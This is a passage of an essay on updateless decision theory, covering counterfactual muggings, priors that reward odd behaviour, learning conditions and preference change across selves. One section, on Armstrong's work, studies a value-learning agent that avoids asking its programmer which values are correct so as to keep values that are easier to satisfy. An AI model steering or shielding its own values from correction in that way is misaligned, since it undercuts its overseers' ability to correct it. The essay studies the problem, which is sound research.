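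Every week's payment has the same expected value under the prior, $4,950, so UDT pays every time. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 for the sake of a world it has known all along doesn't exist. Demski expects that even readers who would gladly pay once will begin to feel foolish.

He then replaces the coin with a digit in the binary expansion of π. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can give each value a probability of one half, as with a coin, but only one value was ever possible. If the agent judges by its original prior, it keeps paying even after calculating the digit. If moral principles are necessary truths, an agent that keeps acting for the sake of a moral theory it has refuted is in much the same position.

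Wei Dai thought UDT's behaviour in the repeated mugging was fine, and another commenter saw little difference between it and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski later accepted that the story persuades only people who already share his intuition. He also sketched a compromise based on bargaining between the heads world and the tails world. For example, if the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times, it could choose the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds, which is two.

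### Lizard World

Demski came to rely more on another example. Suppose the agent's prior assigns 50% probability to Earth and 50% to Lizard World, where lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward the agent if its policy is to refuse all counterfactual muggings. The agent can see that it is on Earth when Omega asks for $100. By the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses if the reward is more than $4,950. If Lizard World has a probability of only 1%, the reward has to exceed $490,050, but the prior could include lizards who offer more than that.

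Nesov's reader made a similar point with No-mega, who also rewards people for refusing. Demski concludes more broadly that the usual claims about what UDT does may not hold for an agent that still has much to learn. When people say that UDT pays Omega, they assume that the prior contains the coin and the deal and nothing that interferes with them. A real agent has to find out which problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior, perhaps one that gives some probability to every world a computer could simulate. Such a prior probably includes worlds that reward all sorts of odd behaviour on Earth.

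Evidence about values can lose its influence in the same way, even if no hypothesis is nosy. In the first version of puppies and rainbows, following the evidence was worth 45 more than always making rainbows. Suppose the prior gives a 1% probability to the existence of lizards who reward a policy of making rainbows everywhere. If their reward is worth more than 4,455, the machine makes rainbows everywhere.

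Dai objected that a Bayesian can have this problem too. Someone might never eat apples because they started out confident that a god who never intervenes on Earth rewards people after death for not eating them. Dai asked why a reasonable prior, which would give such gods a low probability, wouldn't solve the problem for both kinds of agent. Demski replied that a Bayesian has more ways to recover. Observations can lower the probability of the god, and the builders of an artificial agent can correct its estimates of how well its actions will turn out. Neither remedy works against the lizards, because an updateless agent responds only to their prior probability. Demski also doubts that a preference for simple hypotheses would exclude them.

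Dai thinks the remaining difficulty is more about philosophy than learning, since we still have to work out what priors are and what they should contain. On this view, a machine that ignores good evidence about morality has a prior that gives too much weight to lizards or nosy theories, and further reflection might correct the prior. But moral arguments are themselves philosophy, so an agent that hears a new one has to decide whether to treat it as an observation, for which its policy already has a response, or as a reason to change the prior and choose a new policy.

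Another commenter pointed out that there may also be "anti-lizards" who reward agents for paying Omega, in which case only the difference between the two groups' expected rewards matters. Suppose the lizards have a probability of 1%, the anti-lizards have a probability of 0.9%, and both offer the same reward. The agent then refuses to pay only if the reward exceeds about $4.86 million, roughly ten times the threshold with the lizards alone. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, though he doubted that everything would cancel.

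Beings who reward arbitrary behaviour plausibly cancel out, since there is little reason to expect more of one kind than the other. If so, they won't stop an agent from following evidence about morality. Nosy moral theories are less likely to cancel out, because many people give some credence to the view that torture is wrong in every possible world, and hardly anyone gives as much to the view that it is right in all of them.

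### Two conditions on learning

Demski also defines more precisely what an agent must do to count as learning. Let P_0 be the agent's prior, and let P_n be what that prior would become if the agent updated on everything it had observed by time n.

An agent satisfies *Eventual Learning* if at each time t it follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit but can lag behind t. Every observation therefore enters its prior eventually. Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, with time in weeks, and the agent learns in week 1 that Omega's coin landed tails. Through week 9 it still uses P_0 and pays each week. From week 10 its prior includes the toss, and it refuses. By then it has lost $900, but if the coin had landed heads, it would have gained $90,000. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the latest toss is never in the prior, so the agent always pays.

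This would also free the agent from the lizards, once its prior included enough evidence that it lives on Earth. A machine with nosy hypotheses would make rainbows in puppy-world at first and then switch to puppies. The switch is a loss by the machine's original prior, because always making rainbows was worth 100 and following the evidence only 95.

*Learning-UDT* is stricter. For every prior P_n, including the original P_0, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by that prior. With a new coin each week, the agent can meet this requirement by always paying, because none of these priors has been updated on the later tosses. With a single coin it can't, since paying is best by P_0 and refusing is best by P_1. The nosy machine fails in the same way. After conclusive evidence for puppies, its original prior still favours rainbows, while its updated prior favours puppies.

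An updateless agent can therefore satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior limits how long one possible world can reward what happens in another. Demski doesn't know whether a prior can meet this condition and still be broad enough to learn from. An agent with such a prior would also have to explain why the limit should hold in reality, and he concedes that nothing seems to rule out lizards or endless muggings.

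Eventual Learning needs no such limit, but it gives up dynamic consistency. By the original prior, stopping in week 10 forfeits an expected $4,950 in every later week, so at the start the agent would want to commit to keep paying. Demski uses the condition to show what UDT lacks and doesn't insist that a rational agent must meet it. A defender of UDT can say that an updateless agent ignores evidence only when it has a good reason, but Demski answers that a reason that comes from the prior is only as reliable as the prior.

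Eventual Learning goes well beyond what Macé and colleagues proposed, because it revises the prior on ordinary evidence after a delay. In a short entry called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, Demski uses that name for any theory that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Which prior do people endorse?

Demski argues that an agent can distrust its own prior. If the agent rates possible beliefs by how well it expects to do when acting on them, its own beliefs come out best, but Demski says this holds only for beliefs the agent can write down in full. For example, a patient can think that her doctor's opinion is more accurate than her own before she knows what it is.

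He develops the point by supposing that we knew the correct human utility function and could build a machine that followed UDT, so that we had only to choose its prior. A very broad prior would make the machine sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in. A prior that included too much knowledge would make it miss bargains like Omega's that we would want it to accept. It should therefore have exactly our prior, but we don't know what that is. This is why Demski wanted the machine, if it had two candidates for our prior, to update on which one is correct.

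As cousin_it's two-envelopes example showed, an ordinary UDT machine can sometimes adapt to such a discovery without changing its prior. Whether it adapts here depends on what the rejected candidate implies. In an invented example, our real prior gives Lizard World a probability of one in a million, and the rejected candidate gives it 50%. The machine starts with equal confidence in each, so its probability for Lizard World is about 25%. The lizards pay $50,000, but only to a machine that would refuse Omega whatever it discovered about our prior.

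| Policy | Expected value by the machine's prior |
|---|---|
| Always refuse Omega | about $12,500 |
| Always pay Omega | about $3,700 |
| Pay only after discovering that people hardly believe in lizards | about $2,475 |

Even after discovering that we hardly believe in lizards, the machine refuses Omega for their sake. Under our prior, this policy is worth five cents, while always paying is worth about $4,950. But if the lizards looked only at what the machine would do after discovering that people took them seriously, the policy in the last row would be worth about $14,975. The machine would then adapt to our prior without revising its own. A prior that the machine has rejected keeps its influence only if, like a nosy value hypothesis, it assigns value to what the machine does after rejecting it.

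Demski thinks people are in the same position as the machine, because we are still working out which prior we endorse. He describes the correctness of a prior as "subjectively objective" and compares it to Yudkowsky's account of morality. This makes the analogy with values very close, but his argument will therefore appeal mainly to readers who already think there is something to find out. He later described the essay as mostly motivation, and offered *Geometric UDT* as the concrete proposal it had lacked.

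### What to hold fixed

In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, agreed that an agent can't both learn and stay perfectly faithful to its prior. She compared the problem to traps, meaning actions that can't be undone. A cautious agent relies on its prior to avoid them, and so never discovers some opportunities. Kosoy would have the agent keep its prior for physics and learn about logic. It would then go on paying Omega for the coin but eventually stop paying for the digit of π. She believes her formal version of this view implies something like Eventual Learning, though she has not yet proved it.

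How this applies to moral evidence depends on what morality is. If moral principles are like theorems, the agent can learn them and stop acting on the ones it has refuted. But if the right values depend on what people want, they depend on physical facts about people, so the agent keeps its prior over those values and the nosy machine still makes rainbows in puppy-world. Much moral evidence is hard to classify as empirical or logical. When Alice asks her friend whether she must donate, her friend's reply is a physical event, but it bears on a question that may have the same answer in every possible world. The critic who raised commitment races also doubted that empirical and logical evidence are distinct.

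Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, doubts that any general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones. Someone could punish an agent for updating on any given fact, including the fact about which beliefs the agent endorses. An updateless agent needn't avoid information, but it may lose a strategic advantage when it lets information change its policy. In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does encourages the other to keep going. Committing early may make the other driver swerve, but if both drivers commit early, they crash.

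Demski suggested that an agent could get some of both benefits by accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times. Soto replied that this only divides the agent's decisions into those where it learns and those where it keeps its advantage, and that in any single decision it must still choose between the two. He would prefer to study which updates tend to be safe for humans in the actual world.

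If Soto is right, an agent can't know in advance that changing its moral views is safe. Never changing them would keep it from falling for a rival's clever argument, but also from correcting a mistake. Which risk is worse depends on how often it will meet such rivals and how bad its present views are, and it has to estimate both using the same prior it is deciding whether to revise.

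## What if preferences change instead of being discovered?

An agent that revises its moral views may be correcting a mistake or simply coming to want something else. The machine that finds out that people value puppies has learned something that was true all along, whereas Laura came to care more about theft without having been wrong before. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish preferences that change because a person learns something about the world from those that change fundamentally, where no new information explains the difference. On a traditional view in decision theory, only our information ever changes, but Strohmaier and Messerli think fundamental preferences sometimes change too.

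An updateless agent needs a utility function to judge its policies. If its preferences change, it may have different utility functions at different times, and it can't use evidence to decide which one to use.

### Binding a later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "If I lose these ideals," he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." By middle age he has lost them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

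A person who has received a promise can normally release whoever made it, unless something clouds his judgement. A smoker who has asked a friend not to give him cigarettes can't cancel the arrangement by begging for one, and Odysseus couldn't cancel his orders to his crew while he was tied to the mast. But the Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still regard herself as bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married, and her husband is only that man's later self. This makes sense on what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity, which holds that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and that these can be stronger or weaker.

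An updateless agent wouldn't need the document or the wife's help. Suppose the young man thinks his ideals have a 60% chance of fading. By socialist values, giving the land away is worth 100 and keeping it is worth 0, and by conservative values it's the other way round.

| Policy | Expected value by his present values | Expected value by whichever values he ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the land away | 100 | 40 |
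| Give it away only if he is still a socialist | 40 | 100 |
| Always keep it | 0 | 60 |

If he judges policies by his present values, he chooses to give the land away whatever happens. As an updateless agent, he does so in middle age even though he no longer sees any point in it. The last column is the right one if he thinks his later values will be correct, whatever they are. The probabilities are the same in both columns, so UDT doesn't determine which he should use. It is a method for choosing a policy once he has a utility function.

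People often don't want their early preferences to override their later ones. A young man who likes beer but expects to prefer wine at fifty has no reason to fill his cellar with beer, because he wants to drink whatever he will then enjoy. The Russian's values, by contrast, are nosy about his own future, because he wants the peasants to have the land even if he stops wanting it.

The argument from dynamic consistency is weaker here than in counterfactual mugging. An agent that has seen the coin land tails still wants money, and can see that paying was the better plan by its current utility function. But by the middle-aged landowner's present values, the best plan in advance would have been to keep his estate rather than give it away.

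Parfit's view of identity also counts against letting the earliest self decide. He assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly give it less importance. A promise might therefore bind a person less as his connections to the self who made it weaken, and perhaps eventually not at all. UDT instead gives complete authority to the earliest self, which is usually the one the agent now has least in common with.

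Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the example breaks one of Parfit's rules. If nobody can bind another self by a promise, the young man had no right to sign away an inheritance that would belong to a later self. His wife has presumably changed over the same twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her either. And the older man has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories and projects, so he may still have some right to release her. Parfit could reply that the document works by law, not by promise, but this only explains how the young man can control the estate and doesn't give the older man a reason to welcome the arrangement.

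### A mugging across preferences

The Russian at least has early preferences to go back to. Suppose instead that a coin toss in infancy decides whether someone grows up loving music or sport, and that she grows up loving music. Omega now asks her to give up 100 units of utility, all from music. If she had grown up loving sport, Omega would have given her 10,000 units from sport, provided it predicted that she would give up the 100 units as a music lover.

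In the standard mugging, the agent wants dollars on both sides of the coin. Here the loss and the gain belong to different utility functions. Let r be the value of one sport unit in music units. In advance, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 × r − 0.5 × 100,

which is positive only if r is above 1/100.

| Value of one sport unit in music units (r) | Expected value of paying, in music units |
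|---|---|
| 1 | +4,950 |
| 1/100 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | −45 |

The prior contains the probability of each upbringing but not r, and observation doesn't help either. A machine with conclusive evidence that people value puppies can ignore the units of the rainbow hypothesis, as long as nothing links the two worlds. The music lover also has conclusive evidence of what she loves, but Omega's offer links her life to the sport lover's, so she still has to compare the two lives.

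Going back to before the toss doesn't supply the comparison, because an infant has no opinion about whether a great concert is worth more than a great match. Anyone who writes down a single utility function for both upbringings has to pick a value of r, and a different value can reverse the conclusion.

Geometric UDT avoids the choice by refusing to pay. If the disagreement point is refusing Omega, paying loses 100 by the music lover's values, so the rule excludes it however large the sport lover's prize is. The rule allows payment in the ordinary mugging only because the agent has the same values whichever way the coin lands, whereas here the coin also determines the values.

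Possible selves can sometimes trade without an exchange rate. In the symmetric mugging, Omega asks for payment whichever way the coin lands. If the music lover and the sport lover both pay, each is 9,900 better off in her own units, so they can agree to pay without knowing whether music matters more than sport.

### Choosing a rule for forming values

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a similar difficulty in an online exchange with Martín Soto. He was considering a version of UDT in which an agent with limited time to think goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly looks for a good policy from there, and applies that policy to what it knows now. Ngo found it suspicious that the earlier agent knows less but uses the current utility function. If the agent goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is, it is hard to see how it could know what it cares about.

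Ngo considered letting the policy take a utility function as an input, alongside what the agent knows. The earlier agent would then choose the policy that does best across all the utility functions it might come to have. But this means adding up the utilities of different agents, and he saw no standard way to do that.

Ngo's next idea was for the agent to choose a policy P together with a rule V that turns each state of knowledge into a utility function and makes these functions comparable. The agent would look for a pair in which P does well by the values that V produces. Ngo soon withdrew this proposal. He didn't explain why, but an obvious problem is that an agent free to choose its own V could pick one that gives the highest score to whatever happens.

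Ngo ended up with a version in which the agent goes back to its earlier preferences as well as its earlier beliefs. These preferences include some about how its values should develop, and the agent chooses both P and V to satisfy them. An earlier self could then tell the agent to change its utility function. Ngo didn't think this was much stranger than an earlier self choosing the agent's actions, since everyone acquires their values somehow. But he was less interested in recommending this version than in questioning whether UDT should be about going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

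Soto replied that the problem disappears if the agent only wants to maximise a variable U and treats everything else it seems to care about as a means to U. It might learn that dogs produce a lot of U, or that apples do. Ngo answered that nobody can observe U, so the agent needs a rule like V to form beliefs about it. Soto agreed, but pointed out that once someone has chosen V, its output is just another observation, which ordinary UDT can handle.

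Formally, Soto is right that if V is fixed, the combined utility function scores each world by the values V produces there, just as it scores a world by the correct value hypothesis. But everything in dispute then depends on V. For the Russian, V could be "count the values I held at twenty" or "count the values I hold at the time", and these two rules give the two columns of his table. So the difference between discovering values and changing them is which rule the agent accepts, and UDT can't supply that rule.

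Soto didn't think his own proposal described real people, either. V could be very general, such as a copy of the person thinking about ethics, but he thought this would hide the messy way values form. He also worried that an agent maximising U would sacrifice too much for worlds where it cares a lot about things that are easy to make.

Ngo was willing to accept some sacrifices of this kind. In his example, lollipops are easy to make in one world and paperclips in another. An agent that wants paperclips is in the lollipop world, where an agent that wants lollipops asks it for all its resources. The lollipop agent says that, before it knew which world it was in, it committed to giving all its own resources to making paperclips in the other world. Suppose the worlds are equally likely, and each agent can make ten of the easy product or one of the hard one. Without the deal, each agent expects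 5.5 of what it wants. With the deal, both agents' resources go to the easy product, so each agent gets 20 of what it wants in one world and none in the other, for an average of 10. Both agents expect more of what they want, unlike the music lover and the sport lover in the one-sided mugging.

But Ngo would refuse to give his resources to somebody who wanted to maximise pain and asked for them on the grounds that pain was easier to make than pleasure. Soto replied that an agent that purely maximises expected value has to take any such bet that looks good given its beliefs. Adjusting the beliefs to avoid unwelcome bets would only hide the problem.

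### Steering what one will come to value

If the rule is to count whatever values the agent ends up with, the agent may have a reason to influence them. Armstrong works out when this happens, using an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one unit if it is the right thing to produce. It can also ask its programmer which is right.

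If the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values, it expects a utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from baking a cake and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from causing three deaths. Asking leads to each action half the time, for an average of 1, so the agent doesn't ask and kills three people. This is a mistake for a value learner, because the answer would change which values should count. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 by the values the agent would have after hearing the answer, so it should ask.

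Correcting this mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent can already tell that the answer will be "cake", but stays equally divided until it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1, because it will lead to one cake, but not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids the question to keep the values that are easier to satisfy.

Armstrong's remedy applies a rule for ordinary beliefs to credences about values. A Bayesian can't expect new evidence to raise her credence on average, because if she did, she should have raised it already. Likewise, an agent that knows it will hear "cake" should already be certain that cake is right. It will then bake a cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

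The condition has to hold given any particular fact, too. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which product is easy to make, but will find out before acting. If it asks about morality, it will hear that the harder one is right. By symmetry, asking doesn't change its average credence in cake, which stays at one half. Yet asking reduces its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, because it will end up making one unit of the harder product instead of three of the easier one. To remove the incentive, Armstrong requires that for every utility function u, action a and fact h,

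E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h).

In words, no action may shift the agent's expected credence in any set of values, even given some further fact. An agent that meets this condition and judges its future actions by its future values has no reason to avoid free information about its values or to arrange for a convenient answer. Armstrong cautions that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

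Value learning naturally fits the condition when the agent can't influence which values are correct, but preference change usually doesn't fit it. The young Russian expects a 60% chance of holding conservative values later, but he gives those values no credence now. By his present values, signing the document raises the expected value of his estate from 40 to 100, so he would give up as much as 60 units to sign it. He isn't making a mistake by judging his future actions by his present values, because he doesn't expect to learn anything from losing his ideals.

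Armstrong's "indifferent" agent has no reason to interfere with changes in its values. When it switches from utility function u to utility function v, an adjustment cancels any gain or loss it expected from the switch:

new utility = v − (expected v after the switch) + (expected u without the switch).

If the young man expects 100 by socialist values if he keeps them, and 70 by conservative values if he adopts them, the adjustment subtracts 70 and adds 100. He then expects 100 either way, and wouldn't pay a rouble for the document. The agent pursues only u before the switch and only v afterwards, but it has no concern for its later self. Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now.

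### Refining values and replacing them

People can also come to see more clearly what they already care about. London and Mohseni begin with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. The arborist and the baker assume they must either divide it or fight, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. They now distinguish two ways of dividing the orange that they had treated as one option.

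Their main theorem is that an agent can expect to gain by refining its best option in this way before acting. Suppose the Russian has never considered whether to give his land to individual peasants or to the village as a whole. He values "giving the land away" at 100. He expects that, if he thought about it, one version would turn out to be worth 130 and the other 70, but he doesn't know which. If he gives the land away without specifying a version, each is equally likely. By thinking first, he can choose the better one and gain 30.

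The theorem assumes that the agent's present value for the option equals the value it expects, on average, to assign after refinement, which here is 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 70 = 100. It also assumes that the agent thinks the refined versions might differ in value and that refinement is free. If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink, the agent should keep refining until the next expected gain is less than the cost.

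This doesn't cover cases where one set of values replaces another. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, and model only how a person clarifies commitments they already have. The Russian's loss of his ideals violates the assumption about averages. He now values giving the land away at 100, but there is a 60% chance that he will later value it at nothing, so his expected later value is only 40.

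The theorem depends on this assumption because it measures success by the values the agent has after refinement. Without the assumption, an agent could do well by becoming easier to please. If the Russian came to value an idle estate at 1,000, his score would rise tenfold, but his younger, socialist self wouldn't regard this as a success.

Refinement can still make some conflicts between selves less severe. London and Mohseni show that when two values favour different acts, closer thought may reveal a version of one act that is better on both values, so the agent no longer needs to weigh them against each other. If the young man cares mostly about who farms the fields and the older man mostly about living in the house, they could both get most of what they want. But this depends on what the two selves value, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

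### Preferences about "me"

Most people care more about themselves than about others, and UDT has trouble representing even this because its utility function scores whole possible worlds. If someone makes an exact copy of a woman, both copies live in the same world, which gets one score. Each copy may want things to go well for herself, but this preference depends on which copy she is, not just on what the world is like. Such preferences are called *indexical*.

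Preferences that change lead to inconsistency in an example from the comments on Wei Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?*. A woman is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. If the woman thinks beforehand that she is equally likely to end up as either copy, she expects 1 unit from a policy of giving and only 0.5 from a policy of keeping. But once she is the copy who chooses, she prefers to keep the pleasure. She therefore has a reason to change her preferences before she is copied.

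Dai describes three designs for a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions, such as feelings of pleasure. It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the individual it should favour. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Only the second design is stable on reflection. Agents with the other two refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to rewrite themselves. But people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so the stable design doesn't seem to explain human selfishness.

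The last design makes selfishness a case of preference change. A person with such values could freeze them as they are now by adopting a fixed utility function that favours her. Or she might decide that observations should not have changed what she cares about, and rewind her values. If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Dai didn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep an inconsistent decision theory because they like being the way they are.

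He returned to the problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), where he writes that UDT "solves" it only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, which are values that refer to "me". Humans seem to have such values, so a selfish person who wants to follow UDT must first exchange them for similar ones that don't refer to "me". She has a good reason to do this before she is copied, but afterwards the copy who chooses can reply that she made no such commitment and that, by her actual values, she should keep the pleasure.

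### Which self should decide?

Letting the earliest self decide is only one of several options in the literature on preference change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers people whose decisions may change what they value, such as someone deciding whether to become a parent. Her present values may favour staying childless, while the values she would have as a parent may favour having children. She could follow her past, present or future values, or some combination.

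The difficulty with following her future values is that they may depend on the choice she is trying to make. Pettigrew discusses a version of this problem that Paul and Sunstein raised about *nudges*, small interventions that steer people's choices. One way to test whether a nudge was legitimate is to ask the person afterwards whether she approves of it. But if the nudge led her to an experience that changed her values, she may approve only because of that change. The Russian's contentment with his estate is no better evidence that he was right to keep it.

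Acting on present values at each moment is simple, but it gives up the consistency that made UDT attractive. The young man spends resources to bind his older self, who then spends resources to escape the constraint.

Some proposals rely on a standard that doesn't change. In a 2017 draft of his book, Pettigrew lists three, which he calls the ur-utility, higher-order utility and objective utility solutions. The first relies on a stable utility function beneath the changing ones, the second on preferences about preferences, and the third on a measure of value that doesn't depend on the person. Ngo's final version of UDT is closest to the higher-order solution. If there is an objective measure, choosing for a changing self becomes a matter of moral uncertainty again, and later values are useful only as evidence about that measure.

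Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and came to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. In his view, a person should make decisions using her current beliefs about the world and a weighted average of all her selves' utility functions.

Averaging gives the young Russian's later self a say, but the two selves agree only if the weights stay the same over time. Suppose each self gives its own values a weight of 60% and the other self's 40%. The young man then scores giving the land away at 60 and keeping it at 40, while the older man reverses these scores, so they still disagree. Even with constant weights, the average requires a common unit for socialist and conservative utility, just as the music lover needed a value of r. Averaging also doesn't settle the music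 lover's case, because the sport lover isn't one of her past, present or future selves.

Ngo suggested a different way to think of earlier selves as members of a group. An agent might consist of several subagents that vote on its decisions, and a commitment would be a subagent that keeps its vote but no longer learns. He compared this to trauma, which can keep people obeying the rules of their childhood long after they have better options. Ngo thought such a commitment can be useful, since someone who reliably gets angry at a certain kind of mistreatment is harder to mistreat. But the subagent stopped learning before it could know what the alternatives would be.
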